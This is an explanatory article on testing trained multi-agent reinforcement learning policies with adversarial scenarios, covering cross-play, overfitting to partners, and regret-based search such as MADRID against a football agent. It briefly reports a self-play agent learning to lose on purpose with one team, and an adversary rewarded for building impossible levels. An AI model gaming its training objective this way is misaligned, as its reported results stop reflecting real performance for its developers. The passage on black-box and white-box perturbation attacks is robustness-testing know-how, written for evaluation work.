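# Generating adversarial test scenarios for trained multi-agent reinforcement learning policies

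## What is being tested, and what can a tester change?

Adversarial scenario generation is the automatic search for situations in which a trained decision-making system does badly. Here, the systems are trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as football teams in a video game, cars at a junction or drones in a swarm, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Such a system can win nearly every ordinary match and still make serious mistakes. In 2024, a search method called MADRID found own goals and offside passes by TiZero, a football-playing system that had taken 45 days to train. The search starts after training ends, on a fixed policy called the target policy.

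### Learning alone and learning together

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation of its environment at every time step and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, written π, and it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network to make actions that led to more total reward over an episode, such as one match, more probable. A discount factor γ can make later rewards count less toward that total. Most environments involve chance, so the total varies from run to run, and its expected amount is the policy's value. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) explains that the agent does not know at first which actions lead to reward and has to find out by trying them. Training therefore evaluates a policy only in the situations the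 agent encounters during training.

With several agents, the next state depends on what all of them do. The standard model is the stochastic game, and these games differ in how the agents' rewards relate. In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or Go, the rewards add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Football is zero-sum between the two teams and cooperative within each team. General-sum games cover the rest, such as drivers who all want to get home fast without crashing.

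The value of a policy in a multi-agent game depends on its co-players, meaning any other agents in the environment, whether opponents or partners. During training, those co-players are usually learning too, so the problem each agent faces keeps changing.

Many teams run on a single network, a technique called parameter sharing. Every player applies the same weights to its own observation, which includes an index number for that player, so a whole football team can be described as having one policy. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments and found that parameter sharing can make a team less robust to disturbances.

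### Levels

A simulated football match does not have to begin at kick-off. The simulator can put the ball in a corner and half the defenders on the wrong side of it, and play can start from there. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, the paper that introduced MADRID, model this freedom as an underspecified stochastic game. It consists of:

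- a set of states $S$;
- for each agent $i$ from 1 to $n$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}_i$, a set of observations $O_i$ and a policy $\pi_i$ that gives the probability of each action after each observation;
- a set $\Theta$ of free parameters, which the rules of the game leave open;
- a transition function $\mathcal{T}: S \times \Theta \times \mathcal{A}_1 \times \dots \times \mathcal{A}_n \to S$, which produces the next state from the current one, the free parameters and everyone's actions;
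- a reward $r_i$ for each agent, whose aim is to maximise its expected total $\sum_t \gamma^t r_i^t$.

Fixing one setting θ of the free parameters yields an ordinary, fully specified game. That setting is a level.

In the football experiments, a level is a list of 42 numbers, which give the x and y coordinates of the 20 outfield players and the ball. x ranges from −0.9 to 0.9 along the pitch, and y ranges from −0.4 to 0.4 across it. The game's built-in AI controls the goalkeepers, who stay near their goals. Even if each coordinate could take only ten values, there would be 10⁴² levels, which is too many to test them all.

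Starting positions are only one choice of Θ. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) points out that every virtual environment comes from a program. Θ is whatever set of variables that program can vary. It might be the walls in a maze, or the weather and the route in a driving simulator.

The value of a policy now depends on the level as well as on the co-players. For two teams with policies $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$,

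$$V^{\theta}(\pi_A, \pi_B) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t^A\Big],$$

the expected total reward of team A against team B on level θ. Samvelyan and colleagues keep the reward simple. A run counts +1 if A scores, −1 if B scores and 0 if nobody does, and it stops at the first goal or after 128 time steps (a full match has 3,000). A level together with the co-players that the target policy meets in it makes up a scenario. A value of −1 in some scenario does not yet prove a mistake, because the position may have been hopeless; regret, the gap to what the best available policy would have achieved there, is the usual way to separate the two.

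### Self-play and cross-play

A policy that plays with or against copies of itself is in self-play. The word covers a way of training and also a way of evaluating. Cross-play is the evaluation of separately trained policies with or against each other. The standard tool is a matrix. Train the same method several times from different random starting points, let every resulting policy play every other, and enter the scores. Here is an invented example for a cooperative two-player game with a maximum score of 100:

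| First player ↓ / second player → | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run A** | 95 | 40 | 85 |
| **Run B** | 45 | 96 | 30 |
| **Run C** | 77 | 35 | 94 |

The self-play scores on the diagonal have a mean of 95, and the six cross-play scores off the diagonal have a mean of 52. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between the two means, here 43 points, to measure how far policies rely on arbitrary conventions from their own training. A developer who trained only run B and tested it only with itself would report 96 and miss the cross-play score of 30. The individual cells also show that A and C play tolerably well together, while B plays poorly with both.

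A toy game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows how a perfect diagonal can arise. Two players each choose one of ten levers and score a point if they choose the same one. A pair that trains together settles on one lever and scores 1.0 every time, but two strangers who each picked a lever arbitrarily match only one time in ten.

The same paper includes a matrix of real results with nearly as sharp a contrast. Hu and colleagues used one self-play method to train twelve agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, varying the network architecture and random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners but 2.52 with each other.

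That is close to a worst case. An existing Hanabi agent, chosen for its good cross-play scores, got 23.99 in self-play and still got 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports no systematic drop in cross-play among the five driving agents trained separately for each setting. A tester therefore needs to measure the cross-play gap in each case.

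Results also depend on which policies are paired in the off-diagonal cells. These can be separate runs of one training method or, for a more demanding test, policies from different methods. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) reports cross-play tables in which a policy trained by one common method scored 19.87 on a ten-against-eleven combat task with partners trained by the same method, and 16.45 with partners from another method. This was one of the smaller drops among its tasks. Smaller differences in code may matter less. Wolski and colleagues tested only one method, designed for coordination with strangers, in one game. When they varied its implementation details, the mean cross-play score was 4.85 across implementations and 4.89 within them.

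In a competitive game where both sides start on equal terms, a policy's expected result against itself is a draw however well it plays, so only the cells off the matrix's diagonal are informative. On an uneven level, such as one where the ball starts in front of team A's goal, the self-play value $V^{\theta}(\pi_T, \pi_T)$ of a target policy $\pi_T$ can lie anywhere between −1 and +1, and it gives a tester a baseline for that position.

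### The level, the co-players, the inputs and actions

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) says that a test input for a single agent is typically an environment configuration or an initial state, which is to say a level. With several agents, the tester can also change the co-players. Samvelyan argues that co-players add a different kind of difficulty because, unlike a wall in a level, they respond to what the target agent does.

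The tester can also interfere with the target policy directly, which is called perturbation. This can mean distorting what the policy observes, for example by shifting the ball slightly in one defender's input, or replacing some of the policy's chosen actions. Li and colleagues did both. In one version of their action test, all agents followed their own policy with weight 0.9 and a disruptive policy with weight 0.1.

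The distinction between these kinds of change is partly a matter of convention. In *Gimitest*, a paper on a testing tool of that name, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) took two trained Connect Four policies and forced the first player's opening disc into each column in turn. The second player always won when the disc went into one of four columns and always lost otherwise. A tester could classify the forced disc as a level, since the game then starts with one disc on the board, or as a constraint on a co-player.

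It is more useful to divide tests by whether the target policy still receives true information and controls its own actions. If it does both and shoots into its own goal, the decision was bad. If the tester has falsified the input, the own goal shows that the policy is sensitive to faulty sensors or tampering, which may matter a lot for a drone but hardly at all for a video game.

Passing one kind of test is also weak evidence that a policy will pass another. Li and colleagues tested cooperative policies for robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and power grids under 13 disturbances to observations, actions and the environment. Policies that withstood action noise on all agents could still fail when a single agent's observations were noisy.

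### How much access each test needs

Black-box testing uses only the target policy's outward behaviour. With query access, the tester can also submit any observation and see which action comes back. White-box access opens up the network itself: its architecture, its weights and the internal values it computes. (Usage varies a little. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "white-box" means that the adversary sees the global state of the game and knows which algorithms the agents use.)

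| What the tester changes | In football | Least access that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Positions of players and ball at the start | Control over the simulator's starting state; black-box runs of the target |
| Co-players | The opposing team, or some teammates | Control over the other players; black-box runs, often very many |
| Inputs or actions | Where a defender perceives the ball; which way it runs | Control over the channel between game and policy; weights for the most precise attacks |

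A tester can change levels and co-players without access to the policy's internals. Gimitest works with any simulator that has one function to reset the environment and another to advance it by a step, as nearly all simulators do. Samvelyan and colleagues describe MADRID as a black-box method that uses no gradients, meaning it doesn't calculate how the network's output would change with its input or weights.

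Access to the policy matters most for perturbation. A tester who has the weights can compute which tiny change to an observation most reduces the probability of the best action. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) describes what testers can do with less access. Recorded pairs of observations and actions are enough to train an imitation of the target, and perturbations that fool the imitation often fool the target too. A tester who has only observations cannot train such an imitation, and one with no access at all usually resorts to random noise. Attacks that assume less access apply to more real situations but are typically weaker.

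Developers testing their own policy have its weights and need not ignore them just because a real attacker might lack them. White-box tests, which use the weights, may expose flaws that tests with less access miss. Black-box methods are practical because they work across architectures and even on hand-written bots. Kang and colleagues also note that white-box testing tends to be slow.

### Why a win rate is not a stress test

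Researchers usually judge a policy by its average result over many ordinary matches. This average weights each situation by how often it occurs, so a rare situation has almost no weight, however badly the policy handles it.

Suppose a policy always loses from one kind of position, which occurs in 1 match in 10,000, and wins 95% of all other matches. Its overall win rate is 0.9999 × 0.95 = 94.9905%, so the flaw lowers it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A tester who plays 1,000 matches measures the win rate with a standard error of about 0.7 points, some seventy times the size of the effect. That tester also has a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905) of never seeing the position, and would need about 30,000 matches for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

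Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, faced this problem with a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000. At that rate, a 95% chance of seeing one fall requires about 330,000 random trials, more than the number of training episodes. They instead trained a failure predictor on data from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often, and tested the starting poses it rated most likely to cause a fall. This found a fall in a median of 33 episodes. The method relies on the earlier versions failing in similar ways to the final one.

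A directed search is more useful when failures are rare, and some policies fail often enough that random testing will do. Kang and colleagues chose three single-agent policies for their robustness, yet these still failed on 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random configurations. At those rates, a few hundred random trials will very probably find a failure. On simple tasks, random testing even beat many of the purpose-built methods.

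In multi-agent games, the average can also miss unusual positions and unfamiliar opponents. If every test match starts at kick-off, an unusual position is sampled only when play happens to lead there. If every opponent comes from the pool the policy trained with, running more matches will never test the policy against an opponent outside that pool.

Directed search does not sample scenarios at their natural frequency, so the number of failures it finds does not show how often the policy fails. Uesato and colleagues could correct for this by reweighting their samples because they knew the distribution of starting poses, but testers seldom have such a distribution for the opponents a policy may one day face. A search that finds no failures also does not prove a policy safe. Engineers stress-test aircraft collision-avoidance systems by varying climb rates, accelerations and miss distances to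 create worst-case encounters, but *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) states that such tests give no guarantee because they do not necessarily cover every possible encounter.

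## Why do policies overfit to the opponents, partners and settings they trained with?

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to do well in the games it plays during training. The policy and its co-players determine what happens in those games, so the training data reflect their habits. A policy overfits when it scores well under those conditions but much worse with a different co-player or level. This can happen in several ways, and longer training fixes only some of them.

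### States that training never reached

At the start of training, the players act almost at random and visit many different states. As rewarded actions become more probable, play settles into a few routines, and nearly all new experience comes from the states those routines visit. Training keeps improving the network's output in those states. It doesn't correct the output in other states and can make it worse, because a weight update based on some states can also change the output in very different ones. A partner who merely moves at a different pace can then lead the policy into a state where it does something useless.

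*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes this in agents for Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two players share a kitchen and earn points for every soup they deliver. When a human player left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion, even though they had all the skills they needed to make more soup.

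The same paper uses a toy game to isolate the mechanism. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N bulbs. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is even for one animal and odd for the other. Bob sees the bulb and names the animal, and the pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Bob can identify the animal from whether the number is odd or even, so he needs no agreement with Alice. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs separately. Each pair did well together, but they failed when they swapped partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with a partner who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every Alice.

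### Private conventions

In the button game, one rule works with every partner, but many cooperative games have no such rule and the players need an agreement, for example when strangers must all pick the same lever. The card game Hanabi has many such situations. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have to give each other hints about colour or rank. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of an agreement that self-play can produce, in which one player hints "blue" and the partner plays the first card from the left, whatever its colour.

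Such a code can arise by chance. Suppose that early in training, a "blue" hint happens to precede a successful play of the leftmost card slightly more often than other hints do. Training then makes the partner a little more likely to play that card after "blue", which makes the hint more useful, so the first player learns to give it more often. This loop continues until the code is fixed. A second training run with a different random seed amplifies a different coincidence and ends with a different code that earns just as many points. The reward doesn't favor a code that outsiders would understand, and more self-play only entrenches the code each run already has.

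### Missing co-players and circles

A policy also doesn't learn to respond to strategies that no agent in its training population uses. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked kitchen in which tomato soup takes many extra moves to make. A population of agents trained for reward therefore cooked only onion soup, and an agent trained with this population ruined the tomato soup of a human who disliked onions. Adding more agents trained for the same reward would not have helped, because they would also have cooked only onion soup.

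In competitive games, strategies can also beat each other in a cycle, a property called non-transitivity. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that trains against a rock player switches to paper, then to scissors to beat its own paper, and then to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but after three rounds the learner is back where it started.

The same happens with gradual learning. *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites a game in which one player chooses a number x and receives xy, while the other chooses y and receives −xy. The equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing their number alone, is x = y = 0. If both players take small steps of size η in the direction that improves their own reward, then

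$$x' = x + \eta y, \qquad y' = y - \eta x, \qquad x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

The pair circles the equilibrium and drifts slowly away from it, although each step is an improvement against the opponent's current choice.

Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) found in *VGC-Bench* that three trained agents for competitive Pokémon, a two-player battle game, beat one another in a cycle. The first agent, which trained against its own past versions, won 83 of 100 games against the second, which imitated human players before training in the same way. The second won 83 of 100 against the third, whose training opponents came from an equilibrium mixture of its past versions. The third won 62 of 100 against the first. A developer who compared each new agent only with the previous one could go round this cycle and see a win every time.

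Keeping old versions as training opponents helps, since a learner that has to beat rock, paper and scissors together cannot just switch from one to the next. But the pool contains only earlier versions of that learner, so it lacks any strategy that none of them found.

### The founding experiments

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to put a number on this kind of overfitting with a measure they called joint-policy correlation. They trained pairs of agents in small grid worlds with different random seeds and entered the scores in a cross-play matrix. If $\bar{D}$ is the mean on its diagonal and $\bar{O}$ the mean off it, the average proportional loss is

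$$R_{-} = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}.$$

In a laser tag game, where an agent earns a point for hitting the other twice with a beam of light, the mean score on one small map fell from 30.44 to 20.03, a drop of 34.2%. On another map, where the agents could see less of their surroundings, the drop was 71.7%. These scores are the sum of both agents' points, so the pair made fewer tags in total. They don't show that one side had become easy to beat.

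Two other games showed hardly any effect, with losses of 0.3% when agents collected apples and 2.2% when they only had to reach their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues thought this was because neither task requires coordination. They also tried to reduce the overfitting by training each agent against a mixture of policies from several stages of learning, which cut the two laser-tag losses to 5.5% and 15.0%. This improvement is good evidence that the narrow choice of co-players had caused most of the loss.

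*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested trained agents with human partners. Carroll and colleagues built the research version of Overcooked, in which players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps and serve the soup for 20 points. For each of five kitchen layouts, they trained some agents in self-play, some within a population and some with a simple model of a human player. They had recorded about 16 games between people per layout and fitted the model to about half of them. Sixty people recruited online then played all five layouts, each person with one kind of agent.

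The agents that had trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than both other kinds. They came first in three layouts and roughly tied with the best alternative in the other two. Their advantage was larger in simulations with a second human model, fitted to the other half of the recordings. Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly with that second model to find out how well a team with such a partner could score. The self-play agents scored well below that level, so the human model's clumsiness cannot explain the whole loss.

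The failures look like overfitting to a partner. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the upper one and stood waiting beside it while the human filled the lower one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they would go round in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Human players learned to work around these habits, which may be why the differences were smaller in the user study than in simulation.

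The starkest result came a year later, when the twelve Hanabi agents that were nearly perfect with their training partners scored very little with each other. Hu and colleagues also found that cross-play scores dropped as networks grew more complicated, because different strategies began to emerge. Their remedy, Other-Play, randomly relabels things like card colours during training so that agents can't use "blue" as a private signal, but it doesn't remove every convention. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play scored 23.98 points in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play. The paper's own method trains agents to read each hint without assuming any convention, and its simplest version scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play. That nearly closes the gap, though the self-play score is more than three points below Other-Play's. Even so, the agents averaged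 only 13.10 in teams with bots that imitate human players, compared with 12.18 for Other-Play, so a small cross-play gap between agents of one kind doesn't guarantee that they will play well with others.

Policies can also overfit to the levels they train on. For years, researchers tested cooperative learning on SMAC, a set of StarCraft battles with fixed starting positions and little randomness. Ellis and colleagues (2023), who built its successor SMACv2, showed that policies observing almost nothing but the time step could do well on some of these maps. Engineers call such a policy open-loop because nothing that happens in the game affects its choices. Gessler and colleagues explain that if the starting state and the rules involve no randomness, there is always a best team plan that needs only the time and each agent's index number, as in "agent 3 moves left at step 12". A high win rate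 on such a map therefore doesn't show that the agents react to the enemy at all.

### Separating partners from states

Human players, and models of them, behave less regularly than self-play agents, so training with a human model might help only because it exposes an agent to more states. Carroll and colleagues had already considered this alternative to their own explanation. They thought it unlikely because planning agents, which can compute a plan from any state, also did badly with the human model. But they conceded that training on a wide enough range of states might recover most of the loss.

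Gessler and colleagues tested this idea six years later. They trained ten agents separately in self-play, but started the games from states that had come up when different agents played together. No agent trained with another, so the agents could not develop shared conventions. The table gives the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in each kitchen.

| Layout | Gap after ordinary self-play | Gap with added starting states |
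|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states explains most failures in Overcooked, and that the game is therefore a bad test of coordination. For Forced Coordination this seems right. In Counter Circuit the extra states removed a little over half of the gap, and in Coordination Ring only 40% of it. That is the ring-shaped kitchen, where agents have to agree on a direction, so a leftover gap there is just what conventions would produce. (The extra states also came from games among the same ten agents that later met in cross-play, which makes this a fairly generous test of the coverage explanation.)

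Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied partners and levels independently. In their simplest task, two agents in a grid world earn a reward only when both stand on the same one of two goals. All the methods did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Agents trained on a single level overfit to it and failed when the goals moved, even with a familiar partner and even if they had trained with a varied population of partners. Self-play over many goal positions solved this problem, but those agents overfit to their co-player and lost points with an unfamiliar partner. When both the partner and the goal positions were unfamiliar, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied partners on varied levels.

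This comes close to an experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed, in which a single agent trains on arbitrary kitchens. They hoped the variety would force agents to learn the general habits that humans use. In the grid world, varied levels alone did not prevent private conventions. In Overcooked, however, agents that trained with varied partners on generated kitchens did better in cross-play on the five classic kitchens, which they had never seen, than agents trained on those kitchens. They also earned the highest average scores in a user study with 73 human players and two kitchens. The methods that train on one kitchen at a time failed on 100 new kitchens.

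### Narrow expertise or too little training?

A poor score in unfamiliar conditions is evidence of overfitting only if the policy had learned the task properly. Wolski and colleagues therefore excluded implementations whose self-play scores were too low from their cross-play study. Several recent results are harder to interpret.

Angliss and colleagues trained agents on 1, 3, 10 or 30 teams in a Pokémon format where each player brings six creatures and uses four in a battle. There are about 10¹³⁹ possible teams, and the best way to play depends heavily on both sides' choices. When playing with the team they had both trained on, the one-team agent beat the 30-team agent in 92 of 100 games. By itself, this result could reflect undertraining, because unless total training grows with the number of teams, the 30-team agent gets a thirtieth as much practice with each team as the one-team agent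 gets with its only team.

With four teams that were new to both agents, however, the 30-team agent won 67 of 100. A general difference in skill would have favored the same agent in both tests, so the reversal shows that much of the one-team agent's strength was specific to its team. Training with more teams did not always help, though. On the unfamiliar teams, the 30-team agent won only 45 of 100 against the 10-team agent.

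*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested policies that are meant to adapt during play. The policies are transformers, the kind of network behind language models, and take the history of recent games as input, so they could in principle work out what a new partner is like. The benchmark, ICRL4AHT, uses a harder version of Overcooked with hidden information and changing recipes. Jing and colleagues trained the policies on records of play with 80 teammates, all produced by reinforcement learning, and tested them with hand-written teammates.

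On familiar layouts, the two main methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points with the new teammates, while a player acting at random averaged 7.4. When the layouts were also new, the methods averaged 2.6 and 6.9, and the random player averaged 8.0. Scores did not rise over successive games, and larger models helped only a little.

These averages are weaker evidence of overfitting than they seem. One family of teammates could do the cooking alone and scored close to 40 points on most familiar layouts, even beside a random player. A policy that had learned nothing would also score like a random player and show no improvement. Better evidence comes from a layout where the random player averaged zero and the two methods averaged −7.9 and −15.9. The game deducts points for wrong deliveries, so these policies had evidently learned to do something and did it in the wrong circumstances. The second test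 changes both the layout and the teammate, so it can't show which matters more.

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, offer a way to see whose learning has improved a team's score. Let $J_{00}$ be the score of an agent and its partner before training and $J_{11}$ their score afterwards. $J_{10}$ is the score of the trained agent with the untrained partner, and $J_{01}$ that of the untrained agent with the trained partner. Then

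$$J_{11} - J_{00} = (J_{10} - J_{00}) + (J_{01} - J_{00}) + (J_{11} - J_{10} - J_{01} + J_{00}).$$

The first bracket is the agent's own contribution, the second is its partner's, and the third is the effect that appears only when the two trained policies are paired. In a short navigation experiment, one team improved by 1.066 points even though the agent's own contribution was −0.119, so the entire gain came from the partner's learning and the pair's adjustment to each other.

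That agent used Disco103, a learning rule that other researchers had discovered by machine learning. When Luo and Li trained agents for eight times as long, the average gain with a set of ten unfamiliar partners rose by 1.245 points to 1.383. Most of the apparent failure to learn skills that transfer to new partners was therefore due to too little training. Some overfitting remained, as the agents completed the task in 67.7% of games with their own partner after the long run but 46.1% with unfamiliar ones. When the training partner instead learned from separate games, so that the two could not adjust to each other, success with unfamiliar partners rose to 56.3%. Agents trained with MAPPO, a standard method, did about equally well with their own partner and unfamiliar ones, at 94.5% and 95.0%.

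In their Overcooked experiment, however, MAPPO scored 18.49 points with its own partner and 2.99 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103 scored 2.81 and 9.96. Luo and Li attribute this to "convention rigidity" in MAPPO, and they did find that the MAPPO agents collided with unfamiliar partners or blocked them in 28% of time steps, compared with about 10% before training.

The praise for Disco103 is harder to accept. Subtracting the reported changes shows that both methods scored about 13 points with the same partners before training, so both got worse. This happened because some of these partners can cook without help, and an untrained agent mostly keeps out of their way. Disco103 had barely learned to cook, so it had fewer habits that could interfere with its partners.

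MAPPO was not well trained either. Each soup is worth 20 points, so 18.49 points is less than one soup per game. The experiment used Cramped Room, where Gessler and colleagues' fully trained agents averaged 259 points in self-play and 257 in cross-play. Those agents played only with others trained by the same method, which is easier than playing with hand-written cooks. Still, a half-trained agent that gets in the way is weak evidence of how conventions affect a fully trained policy.

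### What zero-sum self-play protects against

Most of the clearest failures with new partners come from cooperative games. Carroll and colleagues explain why with two small examples, in which the other player's mistake helps the agent in a zero-sum game but hurts it in a cooperative one. In the zero-sum game, the agent plans for the opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, the agent counts on its partner to choose well and expects 8 points, but both get only 1 if the partner blunders.

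Two-player zero-sum games also come with a guarantee. On a level θ, let

$$v^{\theta} = \max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma} V^{\theta}(\pi, \sigma),$$

where π is the agent's policy, which may randomise, and σ the opponent's. A policy that attains this maximum has an expected score of at least $v^{\theta}$ against every possible opponent, including those it has never met. In a game that treats both sides alike, $v^{\theta}$ is zero, so the policy at least breaks even on average. Self-play that really reached this equilibrium would make unfamiliar opponents harmless in that sense.

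In large games, self-play usually stops short of a policy that no opponent can exploit. Angliss and colleagues trained a new opponent against each of four Pokémon agents, the strongest they had for each number of teams. After 3 million training steps, each opponent won about 100% of its games. One of the four agents had earlier won matches against a player who had qualified for the Pokémon World Championships. Superhuman Go programs have also lost to opponents trained in this way. Self-play can also go wrong when one network plays both sides. When Angliss and colleagues barred matches between identical teams, agents sometimes learned to lose on purpose with one team and win with the other.

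The guarantee also holds only on the level where the policy attains it. An equilibrium policy for matches from kick-off may play badly in positions that neither side would allow to arise, because playing badly there doesn't worsen its results from kick-off. Lanctot and colleagues point out that policies trained as best responses to equilibrium strategies likewise fail to generalise to parts of a game that no equilibrium strategy reaches. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a test match that starts from such a position, even if training succeeded completely.

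A policy that is hard to exploit does not necessarily make the most of a weak opponent. Lanctot and colleagues compared their training method, which trains against mixtures of policies, with another method on a poker game with a six-card deck. The other method ended with lower exploitability, meaning that a best-responding opponent could gain less against it, but theirs won more against fixed opponents.

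Finally, the guarantee applies to two sides that each act as a single player. A football team fits this description only if its players stay together. Teammates learn to pass and cover for one another as partners in a cooperative game, so they can develop private conventions, as Hanabi players do. A team that no opponent could exploit can therefore fail when one of its players is replaced.

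## How can a policy's mistake be told apart from a hopeless position?

A search for the levels on which the target policy scores worst would turn up hopeless positions. In football, it would soon find positions where an opposing striker has the ball two steps from goal and every defender is at the far end of the pitch. The value there is −1, the lowest possible, and no policy could have done better.

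Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe how rewarding an adversary for an agent's failures can lead to impossible training levels. In a maze task, the adversary was a second learner that placed the walls. It earned reward whenever the agent did badly, so it had an incentive to build mazes whose goal was out of reach. In another experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Dennis and colleagues limited its strength for the first 300 rounds of training. After they removed the limit, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

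For a maze, a program can check whether a path to the goal exists and throw out the level if it doesn't. No such check exists for a football position, which may be lost or safe depending on how 20 players move. The tester needs a score that is low on hopeless levels, even when no one has identified them beforehand.

### Regret and exploitability

Regret is such a score. The idea comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed in 1951 to judge a decision by how much better the best alternative would have done in the same circumstances. For a game between two teams, Samvelyan and colleagues define the regret of the target policy $\pi_T$ on level θ as

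$$\text{Regret}^{\theta} = V^{\theta}(\pi^*, \pi_T) - V^{\theta}(\pi_T, \pi_T).$$

The target controls team B in both terms. The best available policy, π*, controls team A in one term and the target controls it in the other, so regret is what team A would gain by replacing the target with π*. In the hopeless position, team A concedes under either policy, so the regret is −1 − (−1) = 0. If team A has an open goal and π* would score but the target misses, the regret is 1 − 0 = 1.

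Dennis and colleagues give a condition under which regret separates failures cleanly from everything else. Suppose every outcome is either a success, with a reward between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$, or a failure, with a reward between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$. Suppose also that the gap $S_{\min} - F_{\max}$ is larger than the spread of rewards within either class. A target that fails where success was possible then has a regret of at least $S_{\min} - F_{\max}$. A target that succeeds slowly has a regret of at most $S_{\max} - S_{\min}$, which is smaller. On a hopeless level, the regret is at most $F_{\max} - F_{\min}$, which is also smaller. Every avoidable failure therefore ranks above every untidy success and every hopeless level. (Football narrowly misses the condition, because the step from conceding to a draw is as large as the step from a draw to scoring.)

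What π* means needs some care. If it is a best response to the target, the policy that earns the most possible reward against it, then

$$\text{Regret}^{\theta} = \max_{\pi} V^{\theta}(\pi, \pi_T) - V^{\theta}(\pi_T, \pi_T).$$

This is the target's exploitability on that level, or how much more a best-responding opponent scores against the target than the target scores against itself. In a symmetric game, the target's score against itself is zero, so exploitability is just the best responder's score. On an uneven level, subtracting the target's score against itself removes the advantage that the position gives team A.

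"Optimal" can also mean an equilibrium policy, one that guarantees the best possible score against an unknown opponent, and this can give a different regret. Suppose a target always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. The best response to it is paper, which wins every time, so the target's regret is 1. The equilibrium policy picks all three moves at random and breaks even with the target, so the regret would be zero. From here on, π* means the best response.

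### Standing in for the best policy

Nobody has a best response to TiZero, and training one for each level would take a separate reinforcement learning run every time. Samvelyan and colleagues instead use 51 reference policies. Of these, 48 are copies of TiZero saved at different stages of its training, and three are bots that come with the football simulator (easy, medium and hard). The search lets a reference policy $\pi_R$ control team A and puts its score in place of the unknown optimum. This can't overstate the true regret, because $\pi_R$ is one of the policies over which the maximum runs:

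$$V^{\theta}(\pi_R, \pi_T) \;\le\; \max_{\pi} V^{\theta}(\pi, \pi_T) = V^{\theta}(\pi^*, \pi_T),$$

$$V^{\theta}(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V^{\theta}(\pi_T, \pi_T) \;\le\; \text{Regret}^{\theta}.$$

So the estimate is a lower bound, apart from sampling noise. The first line could fail if π* were an equilibrium policy. A reference policy doesn't have to be good overall. If the easy bot scores from a position where TiZero doesn't, scoring was possible. With several references, the highest estimate gives the tightest bound.

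The estimate is negative when the reference does worse than the target. True regret is never negative, because the target could always serve as its own reference. On random football levels, the average estimate was slightly below zero, as expected when TiZero is the stronger side. High-regret levels are exceptions, so finding them requires a search.

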